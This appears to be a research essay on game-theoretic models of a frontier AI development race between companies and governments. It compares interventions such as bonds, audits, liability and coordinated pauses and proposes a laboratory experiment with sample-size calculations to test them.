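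The months before the restart would also be tense. In the main example, monitoring is no longer enough to sustain the 36-month pause after month 18.9, and for about the next 13 months a government would gain from cheating. Each government could anticipate this and might break the agreement first.

The reply is that both countries would have learned a great deal about safety by then. Gan estimates that a joint 12-month pause would lower the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. The leader could lower it to 29% by pausing alone, but if it paused for longer, the follower would overtake it. A joint pause of 24 months would lower the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months would lower it to 2.3%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final level. If the other country's programme carries on, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%, so an agreement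 would also have to cover what happens after the pause ends.

Ending the pause early enough can remove the period in which cheating would succeed. A breakout fails if the leader resumes before the follower catches up, so one begun in the last four months of the 36-month pause would fail. By the same reasoning, a pause of about 25 months would leave no period in which a breakout could succeed, although a cheat could still narrow the gap. Under a five-year pause, that period would last more than three years.

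Extending a short pause would not remove the chips the two countries had already accumulated. To stop that stock from growing, they would also have to freeze their compute. Inspectors could verify a freeze more easily than most other terms, since they would mainly have to look for new chips and data centres. But customers would lose the services that the extra chips could have provided, and the United States would have to accept the kind of limit it now tries to impose on China.

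## The interventions compared, and experiments that would test them

No published experiment appears to have tested any of the five interventions on people in a race. The table compares them using figures already worked out for the 2026 race, with nine rounds, a prize of 100 units and the 60% risk cap.

| Intervention | What it changes | Size needed in the 2026 race | Who must act | How it fails | Strongest evidence so far |
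|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How soon and how accurately a rival can respond | No fixed size, but a rival that sees and copies an Unsafe move cuts the mover's payoff from 103 to 56 | Developers, or a state that requires disclosure | News that a rival is close, or speeding up, provokes others | People coped well with imperfect signals in laboratory games; race models disagree |
| Commitment | The cost of breaking a promise | A bond of 44 units | Developers, and someone to hold the money | A company withdraws its promise without penalty | Talking before play raised joint cooperation with an AI partner from 45% to 81% |
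| Monitoring | The chance that an unsafe move has consequences | 22% detection with a 200-unit penalty; 94% if the only consequence is that the rival copies the move | Evaluators with access, and someone who can impose a penalty | Evaluators see too little, or nobody acts on what they find | Outside testers found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed |
| Liability | The cost of each unsafe move | 44 units a move if every move is caught | Courts and legislatures | The company cannot pay, or pays after the race is over | Boomhower's study of insurance for Texas oil and gas producers |
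| Coordinated slowdown | The speed or prize gained by unsafe work | Unsafe no faster than Safe, or 47% of the prize for the loser | All the leading developers, or their governments | A secret breach, or a rival outside the agreement | Models only; no company is known to have matched a rival's pause |

Liability has the best evidence from real companies, but that evidence comes from Texas oil producers, who were not racing for a single prize. The best laboratory evidence is for commitment, though it comes from a game in which no player could win everything with one betrayal.

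### Which interventions need each other, and which conflict

Fines, forfeited bonds, damages and speed limits all depend on someone detecting the unsafe move. A conditional promise also requires the company that made it to learn what its rival did in time to respond. Monitoring achieves little without a penalty, so the smallest package likely to work in the 2026 race is an evaluator who catches a fair share of Unsafe moves and someone who can impose a large fine.

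Audits of safety work may leave the race as fast as before. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of a commercial prize, and each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The numbers again rest on the AI Futures Project's scenario:

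| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Laboratories race freely | 75% |
| Each must put 25% of its compute into safety research | 53.6% |
| All follow a common rule on the pace of research | 4.1% |

The common rule stretches the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit disappears. Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

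The same model can roughly compare shrinking the prize with making developers pay for the danger they cause. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, which seems to favour sharing the prize over liability. The contest's share falls to 65% when averaged over the two possible orders of removal, because the contest would matter less if laboratories already had to bear all the danger they added. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that the prize drives real companies.

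Transparency can undermine a voluntary pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until each stops for good. If news of a rival's stop arrives very slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news makes that less likely, but it also tempts each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, a small improvement in information can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Very fast information restores that equilibrium. The model doesn't allow firms to resume work after stopping, as real companies can. Still, a slowdown that begins on the same day for everyone would avoid the argument over who goes first.

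In Gan's model, laboratories slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish every capability finding at once, because none can then get ahead. Gan accepts that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they reach foreign rivals. Partial openness might therefore speed up the laboratories that are behind without removing anyone's reason to race. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests a safer first step, disclosing how a company governs itself rather than what its models can do. A company could do this alone without giving its rivals technical help.

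Liability can also undermine transparency by giving companies a reason not to record their failures. If only one company faces a heavy liability charge, its rivals no longer face the threat of retaliation from it.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could test the interventions separately before anyone combines them. All groups would play the 2026 race at the 60% cap. Every participant would start with an extra 50 units, worth £1, so that people asked for a bond would have something to lose without being richer than the others. Unlike in the 2026 experiment, the computer would assign pairs to groups at random, and all groups would play during the same weeks.

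| Group | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | None |
| Hidden rival | Players learn nothing about the rival until the race ends |
| Bond | Each player may put up 50 units; if both do, whoever plays Unsafe first loses them |
| Audit | Each Unsafe move has a 50% chance of being caught and fined 100 units |
| Charge | Each Unsafe move costs 50 units, whether the player wins or loses |
| Speed limit | If both players agree before the race, an Unsafe move takes a company only 1 step |

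In the hidden group, the experimenter would also have to conceal each player's own round earnings, because a Safe player who earned 0.6 units instead of 1 would know that the rival had played Unsafe.

The bond, the audit and the charge would each cost a player who is first to play Unsafe 50 units on average, slightly more than the 44 units gained by moving first. The bond lets a player retaliate against a rival's Unsafe move without paying, while under the charge retaliation costs 50 units and gains only about 47. If players respond to these incentives, the bond should discourage first moves, and the charge should discourage retaliation as well. The audit costs the same on average as the charge, so comparing them would show whether people care about the certainty of a penalty as well as its size. Players could not lose more than they had, so one who had already run up large penalties would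 be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay any more.

### A rival that moves at random

Each participant would play two races under their group's rules, first against another participant and then against a computer program. The instructions would say that the program tosses a coin to choose between Safe and Unsafe in each of the first four rounds and plays tit-for-tat from the fifth. In the bond and speed-limit groups, the program would always accept the agreement.

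The coin addresses the main weakness of the 2026 results, which is that they can't distinguish replies to a rival from plans a player already had. A coin toss doesn't depend on anything the participant has done, so if people play Unsafe more often after the program's Unsafe moves than after its Safe ones, its moves must have caused the difference. The coin also makes the groups easier to compare. If people played each other, a successful penalty would leave only the most determined players making Unsafe moves, whereas the program would make Unsafe moves equally often in every group.

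An Unsafe move also puts the rival half a step further ahead, so a participant might be reacting to the gap rather than to the move. A lottery that gives either the participant or the program a half-step head start would help separate the two explanations. Comparing participants who start behind with those who start ahead would show how position affects Unsafe play.

The experimenters would record three outcomes for each group:

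- how often participants play Unsafe immediately after the rival does, measured against the program;
- how many rounds pass after the first Unsafe move before both players choose Safe in the same round, measured between people;
- how often the player who is behind plays Unsafe, measured against the program after the lottery.

Some races would end before both players returned to Safe. Standard methods for incomplete waiting times could handle these cases, because when a race ends after the fifth round depends only on chance.

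People who know that a coin chose a move can't take it as hostile, and they know that retaliating won't influence the next toss. The program would therefore measure how people defend their position but would probably miss some of the retaliation they direct at human rivals. Telling participants honestly about the program may affect their behaviour less than one might expect. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a group contribution experiment that used programmed players and assigned participants to a human or an AI condition. Cooperation was predicted by the group's behaviour rather than by the human or AI label. However, 18.6% of participants doubted that the group was exactly as described, so the race experimenters should ask people whether they believed the instructions.

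### How many pairs it would take

Two people in a race react to each other, so their choices are not independent. For this reason, Pham and colleagues treat the race as the unit of analysis. The new experiment should also compare pairs, using their average Unsafe rates in the first race.

Suppose these averages have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 10 percentage points, for example from 56% to 46%. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

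n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.10² ≈ 98 pairs.

The next table shows how the number changes under other assumptions. The last column uses a stricter 1% significance level to account for comparing five interventions with the unchanged group.

| Standard deviation of pair averages | 10-point fall | 5-point fall | 10-point fall, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 63 | 251 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 392 | 146 |
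| 0.30 | 141 | 565 | 210 |

Fernández Domingos and Han do not report the standard deviation for pairs, but their published differences between groups imply about 0.24 for individual participants. The standard deviation of a pair's average would be 0.17 if partners' rates were unrelated and 0.24 if they always matched. It probably lies between these values, because partners' rates were positively correlated. That would reduce the number needed from 98 to between 45 and 90. Fernández Domingos and Han plan to deposit their data publicly, which would allow an exact calculation. However, an intervention could widen the spread if some pairs accepted an agreement and others refused, so 0.25 is a sensible starting point.

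Six groups of 98 pairs need 1,176 people. If 72% of recruits finished, as in 2026, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,630. Under the stricter test, 1,752 people would have to finish. At an assumed £6 each, payments would total £7,000 to £11,000, so cost should not be a serious obstacle.

The races against the program would provide about 784 replies to moves chosen by coin toss in each group, roughly enough to detect a 10-point difference between replies to Unsafe and Safe moves within a group. An intervention would have to change this difference by about 14 points for the experiment to detect the change.

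### Results that would count against each intervention

With 98 pairs in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a difference would extend about 7 points either way, so an estimated fall of less than 3 points would rule out a fall of 10. The researchers should record this threshold before collecting data and include every pair in a group when they apply it, even pairs that refuse a bond or a speed limit. If they left those pairs out, they might attribute caution to the agreement when the pairs that signed it were already more cautious.

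Transparency would fail the test if hiding the rival raised the Unsafe rate by less than 3 percentage points. If hiding the rival lowered the rate by more than 7 percentage points, that would suggest transparency makes this race worse.

The bond or the speed limit would fail its test if offering it reduced Unsafe play by less than 3 points. Either could fail because of low take-up, even if the terms worked well for those who accepted. If only 40% of pairs adopted an agreement, it would have to reduce Unsafe play by 25 points among them to produce a 10-point fall across all pairs. Low take-up would be evidence against these interventions as voluntary measures, but not against requiring them by law.

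The same 3-point threshold would apply to the audit and the charge. If the charge worked and the audit did not, people would be discounting penalties they might escape, which would be a problem for evaluators who miss many violations. The charge should also reduce Unsafe play among participants who start half a step behind. If it didn't, making losers pay would not have stopped these participants from taking risks to catch up.

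If participants in the unchanged group played Unsafe equally often after both outcomes of the coin toss, the pattern seen in 2026 might reflect players' plans, or anger at a human rival, more than a need to keep up. Interrupting retaliation would then matter less than deterring the first Unsafe move.

### The Teesside project

Researchers at Teesside University, where Han works, have planned some of these tests. *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* describes their project, which began in May 2023 and would pay people to play an AI race under different kinds of regulation, such as sanctions for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements.

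The project does not appear to have published results from any of these regulation treatments. Its page lists the project as active and shows one article, from 2024, about incentives for auditors. The paper on the 2026 race experiment lists a grant with the same title as the project, but the experiment tested none of these measures. The team may have unpublished data.

The sanctions and agreements would overlap with the charge and the bond in the design above. The rewards would add a test of whether paying people to play Safe works as well as penalising Unsafe moves.

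### Release dates before and after a rival's pause

Real pauses could show whether companies respond to each other when far more than a pound is at stake. A researcher could compare a developer's release dates before and after a rival slows down. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses an archive of benchmark results that would suit this comparison. The research group Epoch AI keeps the archive, which includes release dates for eight developers. Among the five leading companies, the median wait between advances ranged from about 2.6 to 4.8 months. Anthropic's six-week delay was shorter than any of these medians, so a rival could match it without leaving an obvious gap in its releases.

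Safety-testing time would be a more direct measure. A developer could publish how many days passed between the end of training and release, or how many days outside evaluators had with the final model. If companies reciprocate, these periods should shrink after a rival rushes a release and lengthen after the rival pauses. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates without revealing anything about what a model can do.

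Several things could produce the same pattern without any reciprocity:

- An alarming accident, such as the Hugging Face attack, may make every company more careful at once.
- A company may choose to pause when it costs least, for example while it waits for new chips.
- AI may speed up testing, so a shorter period need not mean weaker tests.
- A company may wait for a rival to deploy first and learn from the rival's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show how this can delay deployment, which an outsider could mistake for restraint.

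Researchers could also make the opposite error and conclude that a firm is unwilling to slow down when it is willing. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides how long to wait. A firm that is behind and keeps releasing models after the leader pauses may therefore still be willing to slow down later, so researchers should watch what it does once it has caught up.

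Researchers could remove some of the noise by comparing a company's most advanced models with its smaller ones, since news and staff shortages are likely to affect both, but a rival's pause should matter most for the most advanced. There have been only a few pauses so far, several of them after accidents, so even a careful study would give weak evidence.

### Laws that start at different dates

California's SB 53, Europe's new product liability rules and the audit requirement in Illinois take effect on different dates between 2026 and 2028. Researchers can normally estimate a law's effect by comparing places where it has begun with places where it has not. That comparison is less reliable here because frontier developers sell the same models almost everywhere, so a Californian rule can change what customers get in Illinois. Companies also prepare before a law takes effect, and legislators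 often act after scandals that would have made companies more careful anyway.

A researcher could avoid some of these problems by comparing frontier developers just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it. But there are very few such companies, and the larger ones differ in many other ways.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account identified the changes that mattered. The companies failed to identify 64% of these changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict standard, companies left 70% of the weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. A language model did most of the initial coding and no second person coded the changes independently,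 so the exact percentages need checking.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a framework, though they don't have to list every change. Researchers could test whether the share of unidentified changes falls after the law takes effect. They would have to treat Anthropic separately, because it was already publishing marked-up comparisons in 2025.

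The same records could be used to test for reciprocity among real companies. If developers copy each other, each should be more likely to weaken its framework in the months after a rival does so. But a new model or a change in the law could also lead several companies to revise their promises at once. The data are also limited, since only seven of the 12 developers in Zhu's collection have published two or more labelled versions.

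*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched 4.2 million descriptions of models and other projects on Hugging Face, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes for references to the European Union's AI Act. Such a search can show who documents compliance and what users worry about, but mentions of a law provide little evidence about whether it makes companies safer. To find out whether the law affects the race, researchers would also have to measure testing time, incidents or the pace of development.

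### Evaluators' reports set against company claims

Embedded evaluators can check what companies say about themselves. A developer could first record its claims, such as how long it tested a model or how many incidents it had, with a third party. The evaluator would then check a random sample of them. Random selection matters because a company will seem less honest than it is if evaluators check only the claims they suspect, and more honest than it is if it chooses which claims they check.

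Some differences would not be evidence of dishonesty. METR and Anthropic, for example, measured research speed against different baselines, so both sides would have to agree on definitions beforehand. Redactions could hide the worst discrepancies. Companies that let evaluators in may also be more honest than those that refuse, so the results might not apply to the whole industry.

Much of the case for monitoring depends on how often evaluators find shortcuts, and an experiment could measure this by planting some. A few trusted employees would create harmless imitations of unsafe practices, such as a record of a safety test that was never run, and outsiders would count how many the evaluators found. The evaluators would know that some violations were planted but not which ones. Real violations might be harder to find if managers were hiding them, so the experiment would probably overestimate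 how often evaluators find them.

Even a small trial would narrow the range. If evaluators found ten of 40 planted shortcuts, the estimated detection rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. At the 60% cap in the 2026 race, the fine needed to deter a single Unsafe move would then be between about 110 and 310 units.
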